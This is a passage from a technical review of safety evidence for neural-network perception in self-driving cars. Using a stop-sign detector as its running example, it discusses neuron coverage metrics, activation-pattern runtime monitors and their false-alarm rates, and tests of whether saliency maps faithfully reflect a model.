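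The named concepts may also carry information that their names do not suggest, a problem known as leakage. For example, training the whole model at once could make the "octagon" value 0.95 for an octagon beside a stop line and 0.85 for one without. A reader would take both values to mean "yes". But if the final step computes $20 \times (\text{octagon} - 0.9)$, the results are 1 and −1, so the detector accepts the first sign and rejects the second. The detector still depends on the stop line, even though the list has no concept for it.

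Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 removes this difference. Engineers can also train the final step on the true concept labels instead of the predicted values, so that it does not learn to use such small differences. Both measures can lower the accuracy further, because they discard information that helped on the training data. Neither guarantees that the unit named "octagon" responds to the octagon. If octagons and stop lines almost always appear together in training, the unit may have learned to respond to the line instead.

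## Activations as a test coverage measure and a runtime alarm

Engineers can use activations without knowing what any unit responds to. Before release, they can measure how thorough their tests are by counting how many units the test images activate. On the road, software can compare the activations for each camera frame with those from training and raise an alarm if they differ too much. Both methods resemble established practice for ordinary software.

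### Structural coverage of ordinary software

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's code the tests have exercised. Statement coverage is the share of statements that at least one test has run. Branch coverage also requires the tests to produce both outcomes of every decision. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires them to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. ISO 26262 recommends MC/DC most strongly at ASIL D.

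Suppose a car should brake if there is a stop sign and the car is either near it or approaching fast. The programmer mistakenly writes "near and fast" instead of "near or fast".

| Test | Sign | Near | Fast | Correct result | Result of the faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | brake | brake |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | drive on | drive on |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | brake | drive on |
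| 4 | yes | yes | no | brake | drive on |

Tests 1 and 2 achieve full branch coverage, but the faulty code passes both. MC/DC also requires tests 3 and 4, which change "near" and "fast" one at a time, and both expose the mistake. A coverage report also shows which lines no test has run. A developer can read such a line, find the requirement it implements and write the missing test.

### Neuron coverage and its refinements

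Code coverage reveals almost nothing about a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that for most of the networks they tested, a single random input covered 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the units. They therefore proposed neuron coverage ("neuron" is another word for unit), the share of units that at least one test input activates above a threshold $t$:

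$$\mathrm{NC}(T,t) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \exists x \in T,\ \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t\}|}{|N|}$$

Here $T$ is the set of test inputs and $N$ the set of units. In their example, a photograph of a red car activates five of eight units, so coverage is 62.5%. A second photograph that activates two of the other three would raise it to 87.5%.

*DeepXplore* also generates tests. It changes an image step by step, both to make several similar networks give different outputs and to activate a unit that no earlier test has activated. One of the steering networks it tested predicted a left turn for a road image but a right turn, towards the guardrail, for a slightly darker version. The generated images covered 34.4% more units than the same number of random ones. But the search for different outputs may explain most of the errors it found. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*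 (2019) makes this argument about coverage-based testing in general.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares neuron coverage to statement coverage, the weakest of the measures for ordinary code. Later measures are stricter. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, give formulas for several of them. Suppose a unit's activation ranged from 0 to 10 on the training data:

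- **k-multisection coverage** divides this range into $k$ equal sections and counts how many the tests reach. With five sections, test activations of 1, 1.5 and 9 cover two of them, or 40%.
- **Neuron boundary coverage** counts whether the tests push the unit above 10 or below 0. A ReLU unit never outputs less than 0, so the second target is unreachable here.
- **Top-k coverage** counts the units that were among the $k$ most active in their layer for at least one test.

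Some coverage measures are modelled on MC/DC. One of these, sign-sign coverage, requires tests in which switching one unit on or off independently switches a unit in the next layer, according to *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020). Two neighbouring layers of 1,000 units each have a million such pairs of units. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that reports MC/DC-style coverage alongside the simpler measures.

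### Whether higher coverage means better tests

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest test of the original measure, using 2,095 test suites for eight networks, two of which predicted steering angles. The researchers generated the suites with adversarial attack algorithms, adding a term that rewarded the attack for activating more units. They then correlated coverage with three properties of the suites, with 64 results for each property.

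| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that caused an error | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Realism of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of the network's outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, though they do not call it useless. Their results concern artificial attacks, so coverage might still be a better guide to errors on ordinary photographs.

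In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) addressed this using five networks and unaltered images from four datasets. They grouped similar errors and counted each group as one fault, because a hundred signs missed in the same low sun probably come from one problem. Coverage did not correlate with the number of faults.

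A measure of image diversity did better, without access to the network under test. It represents each image by its activations in a separate network, VGG-16, and calculates the volume that the activation vectors span. In two dimensions, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a squared volume of 1, while the more similar pair (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) gives 0.36. Activations can therefore help in choosing test images even if coverage of the tested network's own units does not.

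Yang and colleagues also tested whether coverage identifies good images for retraining. They found no significant difference in quality between networks retrained on generated images that raised coverage and networks retrained on generated images that did not. Gradient-based attacks also found more failures than coverage-driven generation. But retraining on the attack images did not repair the failures that coverage-driven generation had found, so neither method could fully replace the other.

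The question remains open for newer measures and networks. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage measures on transformer language models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise, which suggests that the measures mostly respond to novelty. They were better at tracking the diversity of a test suite, with the expected result in 26 of 33 configurations for one kind of diversity and 30 of 33 for another. These are text models, so the results are only indirect evidence about camera networks.

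Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined NLC, a recent coverage measure based on how much activations vary and how they vary together. If two tests give activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with activations of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the suite still includes the first two tests. The inventors of NLC avoid such drops by ignoring tests that do not raise the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. For one network, shuffling the same images changed the result by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a manufacturer cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

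Kim and colleagues also object to judging coverage by the number of faults a test suite finds. A suite of only extreme cases can find many faults while leaving most ordinary situations untested, and coverage might still reveal that gap. This is a fair defence of coverage as a measure of completeness, but someone would have to show that a suite that covers the network's units also covers the situations a car will meet. Schwalbe requires a method that produces safety evidence to measure what is needed and to be known to work, and neuron coverage has met neither condition.

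### Why the analogy with code coverage weakens

Aghababaeyan and colleagues point out that testers of ordinary software assume inputs that run the same part of the code tend to pass or fail together, so one test can stand for many. In a neural network, two nearly identical images can activate the same units and still get different results, so a successful test on one is little evidence that the other would pass.

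Neuron coverage also doesn't measure which units activate together. In the two-unit example of superposition, separate photographs of a bicycle wheel and a brick wall achieve 100% coverage, yet the detector fails on a bicycle leaning against the wall. Requiring tests of every combination is impractical, since even 40 units have more than a trillion on-off combinations.

A gap in coverage is also harder to interpret in a neural network than in ordinary code. An inactive unit has no associated requirement, so the engineer has to find out what activates it before deciding whether a test is missing. The gap indicates a missing test if the unit responds to snow, but not if it responds to a pattern that never occurs on roads. Full coverage doesn't show that the tests are sufficient either, because a test set can activate every unit in a stop-sign detector without including a stop sign without a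 stop line on the road. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that the correlation between coverage and fault detection is disputed even for ordinary software.

### An activation-pattern monitor

A runtime monitor uses the activations from training as a reference for each new decision. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, proposed the following procedure:

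1. Choose a layer close to the output and, if it is large, keep only the units with the most influence on the decision.
2. Run the trained network on the training images again. For each correctly classified image, write 1 for every unit with a positive activation and 0 for every other unit.
3. Store these patterns separately for each class.
4. For a new image, take the patterns for the class the network has chosen and count the positions in which the new pattern differs from the closest of them. This number is the Hamming distance.
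5. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold, chosen with labelled images that were not used in training.

Suppose the monitor uses eight units and has stored three patterns for "stop sign": 11010010, 11010011 and 11000010. The network classifies a partly snow-covered sign as a stop sign with the pattern 11110010. This differs from the first stored pattern only in the third position, so the distance is 1. The network also classifies a red advertisement as a stop sign, with the pattern 01011110. Its distances to the stored patterns are 3, 4 and 4, so the smallest is 3. With a threshold of 1 or 2, the monitor accepts the real sign and raises an alarm for the advertisement. With a threshold of 0 it raises an alarm for both, and with a threshold of 3 for neither.

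The number of accepted patterns grows quickly with the threshold. For a single stored pattern of eight units, a threshold of 1 accepts 9 of the 256 possible patterns, a threshold of 2 accepts 37, and a threshold of 3 accepts 93.

### Results on digits, traffic signs and a highway system

Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on handwritten digits and on photographs from a German traffic-sign dataset, where they monitored only the stop-sign class and used 21 of the 84 units in the layer. The counts in the table are calculated from their published percentages, assuming 10,000 digit images and 240 stop-sign images, which fit those percentages.

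| Images | Threshold | Alarms | Alarms on wrong decisions | Alarms on correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 766 | 82 | 684 |
| Digits | 1 | 201 | 44 | 157 |
| Digits | 2 | 60 | 19 | 41 |
| Stop signs | 0 | 79 | 8 | 71 |
| Stop signs | 1 | 36 | 7 | 29 |
| Stop signs | 2 | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| Stop signs | 3 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

For stop signs, raising the threshold from 0 to 3 removed 66 of the 71 false alarms and two of the eight correct alarms. This is promising, but the numbers are small, and Cheng and colleagues used the same images to compare thresholds and to report the results. They give an error rate only for the traffic-sign network as a whole, so the share of stop-sign errors that the monitor missed is unknown. The digit network made 119 errors, and the monitor caught 19 of them (16%) at a threshold of 2.

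They also applied the monitor to a highway driving system whose network uses lane positions and vehicle boxes to decide which vehicle is directly ahead. They describe the set-up but report no alarm rates for it.

### Monitors based on activation statistics

On-off patterns discard the size of an activation. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes a variant that stores each unit's minimum and maximum over the training data, so that a new value outside this range can raise an alarm. Neuron boundary coverage uses the same range in testing before release, when engineers try to produce values outside it.

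Other monitors describe the typical activations for each class by their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and measure how far a new list of activations $a$ lies from them:

$$d^2 = (a-\mu)^T\, \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)$$

If two units vary independently, $d^2$ is the sum of their squared deviations, each measured in standard deviations. Suppose the first unit has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. New activations of 5 and 7 are 4 and 1 standard deviations above their means, so $d^2$ is 17. This is large even though both units are on, as they usually were in training. Methods of this kind are meant to detect out-of-distribution inputs (inputs unlike the training data).

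Recent work on driving has moved from classifiers to object detectors. *TRIM* (2026) points out that confidence scores alone are not enough for detectors, because a missed object may leave no box to score. It monitors activation statistics over time in detectors that use lidar, a laser scanner. It cites previous work that found the early layers of such detectors more informative than the final ones, because their finer spatial resolution suits sparse laser points. Cheng and colleagues had chosen a layer near the output, so a manufacturer cannot assume that a layer that works for a camera classifier also works for a lidar detector. *LFA* (2026) addresses runtime monitoring of camera detectors, and *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) concerns detectors that miss safety-critical objects.

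### False alarms per hour

Studies of out-of-distribution detectors often report the share of familiar inputs that raise an alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. Even a low false alarm rate can be too high for a car, because a camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour.

| False-alarm rate per frame | False alarms per hour | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
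| 1% | 1,080 | 3.3 seconds |
| 0.1% | 108 | 33 seconds |
| 0.01% | 10.8 | 5.6 minutes |
| 0.0001% | 0.108 | 9.3 hours |

In the stop-sign experiment, the best setting raised a false alarm on 5 of 240 images, or 2.1%. If a car checked 30 images per second and had a stop sign in view for two minutes of every hour, this rate would give 75 false alarms an hour. The rate could be higher on the road, where images differ more from the training data.

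Rare errors make the problem worse. Suppose 10 frames an hour contain a dangerous error and the monitor catches 9 of them. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it also raises about 1,080 false alarms an hour, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

Waiting for several alarms in a row before reacting can filter out isolated false alarms, but not those that persist across frames. If false alarms were independent, three consecutive ones at a rate of 1% would occur about once in nine hours. But neighbouring frames are very similar, so an unusual shadow may raise an alarm in all of them. If the 1,080 false alarms per hour came in runs of 90 frames, they would form 12 three-second episodes, and waiting for three alarms in a row would remove none of them.

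Waiting also delays the alarm. Three frames take a tenth of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between the average time to a false alarm and the delay in detecting a real change. Its monitor uses a trajectory predictor's errors instead of activations, but the same trade-off applies to an activation monitor.

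### Fallbacks and errors without an alarm

An alarm can be useful even if nobody knows its cause. The car can slow down, rely more on radar or a map, or ask the driver to take over. Cheng and colleagues suggest using the alarm when combining sensors, and an ISO/IEC report on functional safety and AI mentions internal activations as a monitoring signal. The fallback has to be safe whether the cause is snow, glare or a harmless new billboard. If the fallback is hard braking on a motorway, frequent false alarms create a new hazard.

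Cheng and colleagues argue that their monitor is relatively easy to certify, because an alarm always means that the new pattern lies outside the stored set and its accepted neighbours. The network's decision can still be correct, as it was for 5 of the 11 alarms raised at the highest threshold in the stop-sign experiment.

The absence of an alarm guarantees even less. Suppose a detector has learned to rely on stop lines and wrongly reports a stop sign at a car park entrance because of a white line on the ground. If the line activates the same units as the training images did, the distance is 0 and the monitor raises no alarm. The monitor only compares activations with those from the training data, so it does not flag a spurious feature that the detector learned from that data. In the digit experiment, 37 of the 119 errors raised no alarm even at a threshold of 0, because their patterns exactly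 matched those of correctly classified training images.

Measuring the same layer more precisely does not always help. In the superposition example, the bicycle against the wall and the octagon produce identical activations, so no monitor of that layer can distinguish them. A monitor of an earlier layer might, if the two inputs still differ there and the training data did not include similar bicycles labelled as stop signs.

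## Tests of whether a saliency map reflects the model

An engineer can count a runtime monitor's mistakes because labelled test images show which of the network's decisions were wrong. No such labels exist for saliency maps. People can mark where the stop sign is in a photograph, but they cannot mark which pixels a trained network used, which is what the map is meant to show.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of correct answer. The first is the features that define the object in the data, such as the octagonal shape of a stop sign. The second is the features that influence the model's score, which may include the stop line. A test of faithfulness needs the second kind, but it is not available for real networks, so each test measures a substitute, such as whether the map changes when the network does.

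### Randomising the weights or the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) set a minimal requirement that a map explaining a network should change when the network changes. An edge detector, which marks sharp brightness changes in an image, cannot meet this requirement because it does not use the network, but its output looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

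"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. The first replaces the learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compares the map at each stage with the original. The test was run in 17 stages on Inception v3, a classifier of photographs, and also on small networks for images of digits and clothing. The second test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it gets more than 95% of the training images right, which it can do only by memorising them. If a method produces similar maps for this network and for a properly trained one, the maps contain no information about how images relate to their labels.

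The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. In the label test, the guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but they still highlighted most of the digit and would have looked plausible to a reader.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results, because both multiply slopes by the pixel values. Suppose an image has four white pixels with value 1 and four black pixels with value 0. The slopes at the white pixels are 2, −1, 1 and −2 before randomisation and 1, 2, −2 and −1 afterwards. The black pixels get zero in both maps, whatever their slopes. The rank correlation between the two maps is 0, so the method passes by this measure. If the engineer ignores the signs, as many heat maps do, the correlation is 0.78, because both maps highlight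 the white pixels. Adebayo and colleagues found the same pattern in Inception v3. The correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation.

A pass shows only that the map depends on the weights or the labels. A program that seeded a random-number generator with the weights and drew the resulting noise would pass both tests. A clear failure is more informative, because a map that does not depend on the weights cannot help debug them.

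### Objections and revised tests

A map can also stay the same because the image contains only one thing to highlight. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. A random network and a trained one may both respond to it, and for the trained network the digit is also the correct thing to highlight. They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map differs from a random network's map. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. For the random network, the maps highlighted both photographs. For the trained network, they highlighted only the espresso, with guided backpropagation as well as with the plain gradient.

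Yona and Greenfeld present example maps rather than similarity scores over a large test set, but their evidence does weaken the case against guided backpropagation. They accept the basic requirement but conclude that it may be too weak to distinguish between methods. Their objection also applies to the 64-by-64 stop-sign patch, because one object fills most of it. Full camera frames with several objects would be a fairer test.

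Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. They replaced the 30 most highlighted regions of each image with blurred copies and measured how quickly the score fell, averaged over 1,000 photographs. Guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, which nearly reverses the ranking from randomised weights. They give two reasons for the discrepancy.

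Noise is one factor that can improve a map's score in a test that rewards change. The usual similarity measures depend on how two maps vary together, and two maps of unrelated noise do not vary together at all, so they get the best possible score. Plain gradient maps are noisy, so part of their good result may come from the noise.

The other reason is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network intact. Strong activations in the untouched lower layers tend to dominate the output whatever weights lie above them. Binder and colleagues prove a formula for the chance that random weights make a weaker group of activations contribute more than a stronger group of equal size. If the stronger group is ten times as strong, the chance is about 3%. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. In one such network, the class scores still correlated strongly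 with the original scores after the researchers randomised a layer. A faithful map should then stay similar too, and the test would penalise it. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect on the map.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two revisions. One averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods, and randomises the layers from the bottom up. The other drops the comparison between maps. It measures how complex the map is before and after randomising the entire network:

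$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat{e}$ is the random network's map, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a map's values, which is low if most values are nearly equal and high if they are evenly spread. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, $q$ is 0.25. A higher $q$ counts as better, on the assumption that a random network's map should contain less structure.

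The entropy test ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, contrary to the findings of Adebayo and colleagues. No method was consistently best, and in some settings the test ranked LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad slightly below a random map. Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the tests, with 1 as a perfect score. The two revised tests scored between 0.53 and 0.74, depending on the network and the methods compared, a modest improvement on the original test, which scored between 0.52 and 0.69.

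*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies randomisation tests to object detectors. An engineer running these tests has to decide which bounding box to compare, because a randomised detector may no longer report the stop sign.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion curves, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced together with RISE, test a saliency map on the trained network itself. The test removes pixels in the order the map ranks them, runs the network after each step and plots the score. If the map ranks the pixels well, the score should fall quickly and leave a small area under the curve.

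For example, two maps of the same stop-sign patch might give these scores:

| Pixels removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.52 |

Each fifth of the curve contributes its width times the average of the scores at its two ends. The first fifth of map A contributes 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and all five add up to 0.32. Map A ranks the pixels better than map B by this measure, but 0.32 is meaningful only when compared with a baseline, such as removing pixels in random order. If that gave 0.33, map A would be barely better than chance and map B considerably worse.

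Insertion instead starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better. The two tests can rank maps differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out maps did better on insertion. The paper prefers deletion because the first altered images are still close to the original, whereas insertion starts far from it.

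Deletion also requires choosing what replaces the removed pixels, and this choice can change the result, separately from the problem that masked images look unlike anything in training. Suppose a pedestrian detector relies mainly on a dark coat and less on the face. If the replacement is black, removing the coat lowers the score only from 0.9 to 0.8, while removing the face lowers it to 0.6. A map that wrongly ranks the face first then gets the smaller area under the deletion curve, which counts as the better result. If the replacement is white, removing the coat lowers the score to 0.2, and the map that ranks the coat first gets the smaller area. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues, from theory and examples, that rankings by deletion and insertion are highly sensitive to this choice.

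*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, lists two further choices that affect the outcome: the size of the removed patches, and whether the curve follows the class the network predicted or the correct one. The second choice matters when the stop-sign network misses a sign, because the curve can then test an explanation of either the wrong answer, "neither", or the weak evidence for the right answer, "stop sign".

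For detectors, Petsiuk and colleagues replaced the class score with the similarity measure from D-RISE. The curve can therefore fall because the box has moved, even though the detector still recognises the sign.

A small deletion area is evidence that the highlighted pixels matter to this network, for this image and this replacement. It does not show that the map highlights all the important pixels. If the lettering and the octagon are each enough for a high score, the curve stays high until both are deleted. A map that ranks one first and the other last therefore gets a large area, even though the feature it ranks first is important.

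### Remove and retrain

The score may fall during deletion only because the network was not trained on images with missing pixels. Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy, remove and retrain (ROAR), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They compute a map for every image, replace the highest-ranked pixels (the top 30%, for example), and train a new network on the altered images. If its accuracy is much lower, the removed pixels contained information that the remaining ones don't provide. They train five networks for each method and share of pixels to average out chance differences between runs.

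They checked the design on artificial data in which they knew which features were informative. When they removed the uninformative features first, accuracy did not fall until they had removed 75% of the features and started on the informative ones.

Several common attribution methods did about as well as a random ranking of pixels, according to the summary in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) repeated the test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and a version of SHAP, accuracy did not fall until about 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM was among the methods that did better. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that Integrated Gradients did poorly on CIFAR-10, although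 it satisfies its axioms. That comparison took 120 training runs (eight methods, five shares of pixels and three repetitions), too many to repeat on a large set of photographs.

The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is not the network the map was meant to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, rather than those a particular model uses. In the running example, the detector relies on the stop line, and a faithful map ranks the line first. If ROAR removes the line from every image, the new network can learn to recognise the octagon instead and may be just as accurate. The faithful map then scores poorly. A map that ranked both the line and the octagon highly would score better, even though the original detector made little use of the octagon.

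The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a map traces the outline of a stop sign, the grey area left behind is an octagon, and the new network can learn that grey octagons are stop signs. The variant Remove and Debias (ROAD) reduces such effects by replacing the fixed colour with values closer to the original data.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a further problem with ROAR. Altering a finished map, for example by blurring it, often improved its result, even though the alteration uses neither the network nor the data and so cannot add information about how the network decides. On three image datasets, blurrier maps tended to do better, and the same pattern appeared in ROAD. A likely reason is that a blurry map removes whole areas, while a noisy one removes scattered pixels whose neighbours contain nearly the same information. This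 would also help explain Grad-CAM's good results. A method that does no better than random in ROAR may therefore have produced maps that were too noisy rather than wrong.

### Pointing games and human boxes

The pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) checks whether the brightest point of a map for a given class lies on an object of that class, using boxes or outlines that people have drawn. It requires no masking or retraining. Accuracy is the percentage of images in which the point lies on the object. Other tests measure how much of the map's highlighted area overlaps with the box.

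The original paper presents the game as a test of how selectively a map locates objects in crowded scenes. It is less suitable as a test of faithfulness because the box marks what a person would look at, so the game measures plausibility. If the detector relies on the stop line, a faithful map fails because its brightest point is on the road, while a map that only traces the strong edges of the sign passes. When Petsiuk and colleagues introduced deletion and insertion, they argued that a comparison with human boxes cannot establish whether the highlighted region caused the decision.

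A map may score well without depending on the image. The stop sign is usually near the centre of its patch, so a map with a single bright dot in the middle would score well nearly every time. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) therefore compared saliency maps both with random maps and with maps that favour the centre. Its result was negative for classifiers that distinguish AI-generated images from photographs, but it cites a comparison on photographs of objects in which several methods did beat a random baseline. Papers that apply saliency maps often show just a few examples, too few for a reader to tell an informative map from a general preference for the centre.

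A hit is more useful once an experiment has shown what the detector relies on. If painting out the line leaves the score unchanged and covering the sign lowers it to nearly zero, the sign's outline is a reasonable reference for checking the saliency map on that image.

### Planted features

Researchers can also build a task in which they know in advance which parts of the image matter. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places six kinds of geometric shape on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds contain no information about the class, so highlighting them is an error. In a photograph of a bird, by contrast, the network may use the branches and sky. Some of the shapes are very small, which exposes methods that produce coarse maps.

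Even on such a task, the network might recognise a square by one corner, in which case the outline of the whole shape would be the wrong answer key. *ShapBPT* (2026) removes this doubt by replacing the network with a formula:

$$\nu(S) = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}$$

The output is the share of the object's pixels $G$ that are among the visible pixels $S$. If 300 of a sign's 1,000 pixels are visible, the output is 0.3. Each pixel of the sign contributes equally by definition, so the correct attribution is known. But the formula has no layers or activations, so Grad-CAM and related methods cannot run on it.

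Other tests use data with known logical rules. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, train networks on data with AND and OR relations between inputs. None of the saliency methods they analysed captured all the information needed for the classification in every scenario. Shapley values can be the same for AND and OR. Suppose one stop-sign detector outputs 1 only when it finds both the octagon and the lettering, and another outputs 1 when it finds either. When both features are present, each gets a Shapley value of 0.5 in both detectors. Snow on the lettering would make only the first detector miss the sign, but the attributions do not show this difference.

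*Feature salience* (2026) reports that explanations followed the visual prominence of image structures more than how informative they were. Planted features tend to be easy to see, and the paper warns that conspicuous ones, such as artificial lesions in medical images, may inflate test results. It recommends planting features that blend into the background. A method that highlights anything conspicuous would highlight a bright marker on a stop sign whether or not the detector used it.

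Results on simple tasks may also not apply to more complex ones. In early experiments for *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), the researchers generated images by rules so that they could calculate correct maps, but they had to use very simple models. The results did not indicate what they later found with more complex models and data.

The planted markers in the D-RISE experiment and in Hogan's drone images are closer to practice, because they involve real detectors and photographs. But they don't fully establish what a correct map would highlight either. The D-RISE detector lost only some of its accuracy on stop signs without the marker, so it evidently used the signs as well. A map that highlighted only the marker would have been incomplete, and one that also highlighted the sign would have been partly right.

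### Whether the tests agree

Tests that measure the same property should rank saliency methods in roughly the same order. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* borrowed ways of checking this from psychology, where researchers also have no known correct values for traits such as intelligence. One check ranks the methods separately on each image and measures how far the rankings agree. Another compares the scores that different tests give to the same maps. According to the summary in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), popular faithfulness tests correlated weakly, and the method ranked first by one was often ranked last by another.

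*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger comparison, which applied 20 tests to 17 methods on photographs, medical scans and three-dimensional data. Eleven of the tests were meant to measure faithfulness. The table shows how some familiar methods ranked on image data, from 1 (best) to 17. Pixel flipping is an older relative of deletion.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Pixel flipping | ROAD |
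|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | 4 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 8 | 10 | 2 | 17 |
| Plain gradient | 9 | 15 | 9 | 13 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| Occlusion | 15 | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| LIME | 17 | 17 | 17 | 10 |

Guided backpropagation ranks second on the pixel-flipping test and last on ROAD, so a manufacturer could defend or reject it by choosing the test. Occlusion's rank varies just as widely across all eleven tests, from second to sixteenth. For occlusion and three other methods, the tests agreed significantly better than random rankings would in only about 27% of cases.

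The tests did agree in a large majority of cases for expected gradients and two other methods based on SHAP. Expected gradients was consistently among the best for faithfulness and stability under small changes, though no method did well on every criterion and type of data. This makes it a reasonable first choice, but Klein and colleagues compared the 17 methods only with one another. They state that they did not measure how faithful any method is in general, so even the best one could be unfaithful.

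Newer work has not produced a test that can establish whether a saliency map reflects the model. *XAI-Units* (2025) offers unit tests for attribution methods because the usual measures rank methods only roughly and, without correct attributions for comparison, cannot show how good a method is in absolute terms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several different tests and reporting where they disagree.

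Agreement between tests would not show that they measure faithfulness either. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) points out that reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. Tests that all favoured blurry maps, for example, would agree with one another whether or not those maps were faithful.

A good test result also applies only under similar conditions. Klein and colleagues found that rankings of methods mostly carried over between datasets and between network designs for the same type of data. However, the ranks of Grad-CAM and its relatives varied more between designs, and LRP ranked differently on convolutional networks and transformers. A supplier that replaces a convolutional detector with a vision transformer would have to test these methods again.

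Most published results are also averages over many images. A method with a mean deletion area of 0.32 over 1,000 patches may still produce individual maps with areas of 0.6 or more. An investigator who examines one map after an accident would need to test that map on that image, for example by covering the highlighted region and running the detector again.

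## Unstable maps and proven limits of attribution

Even if a map passes such a test, the next camera frame may get the same score but a different map. An investigator then can't treat either map as an account of how the detector recognises stop signs.

### Shifting the pixel values

Software can store black as 0 and white as 1, or black as −1 and white as 0. The choice doesn't affect what an image shows, but Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) found in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* that it can change a saliency map. They trained a network on handwritten digits in the 0-to-1 encoding, then copied it and adjusted only the constants in the first layer so that the copy gave the same outputs for the same digits in the other encoding.

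For the two-pixel network with score $s = 3\max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2)$, the adjusted copy is $3\max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2 + 1)$. The input (0.8, 0.3) becomes (−0.2, −0.7), and both networks return 3.9 with slopes of 6 and −3. Multiplying each slope by its pixel value gives 4.8 and −0.9 in the original but −1.2 and 2.1 in the copy.

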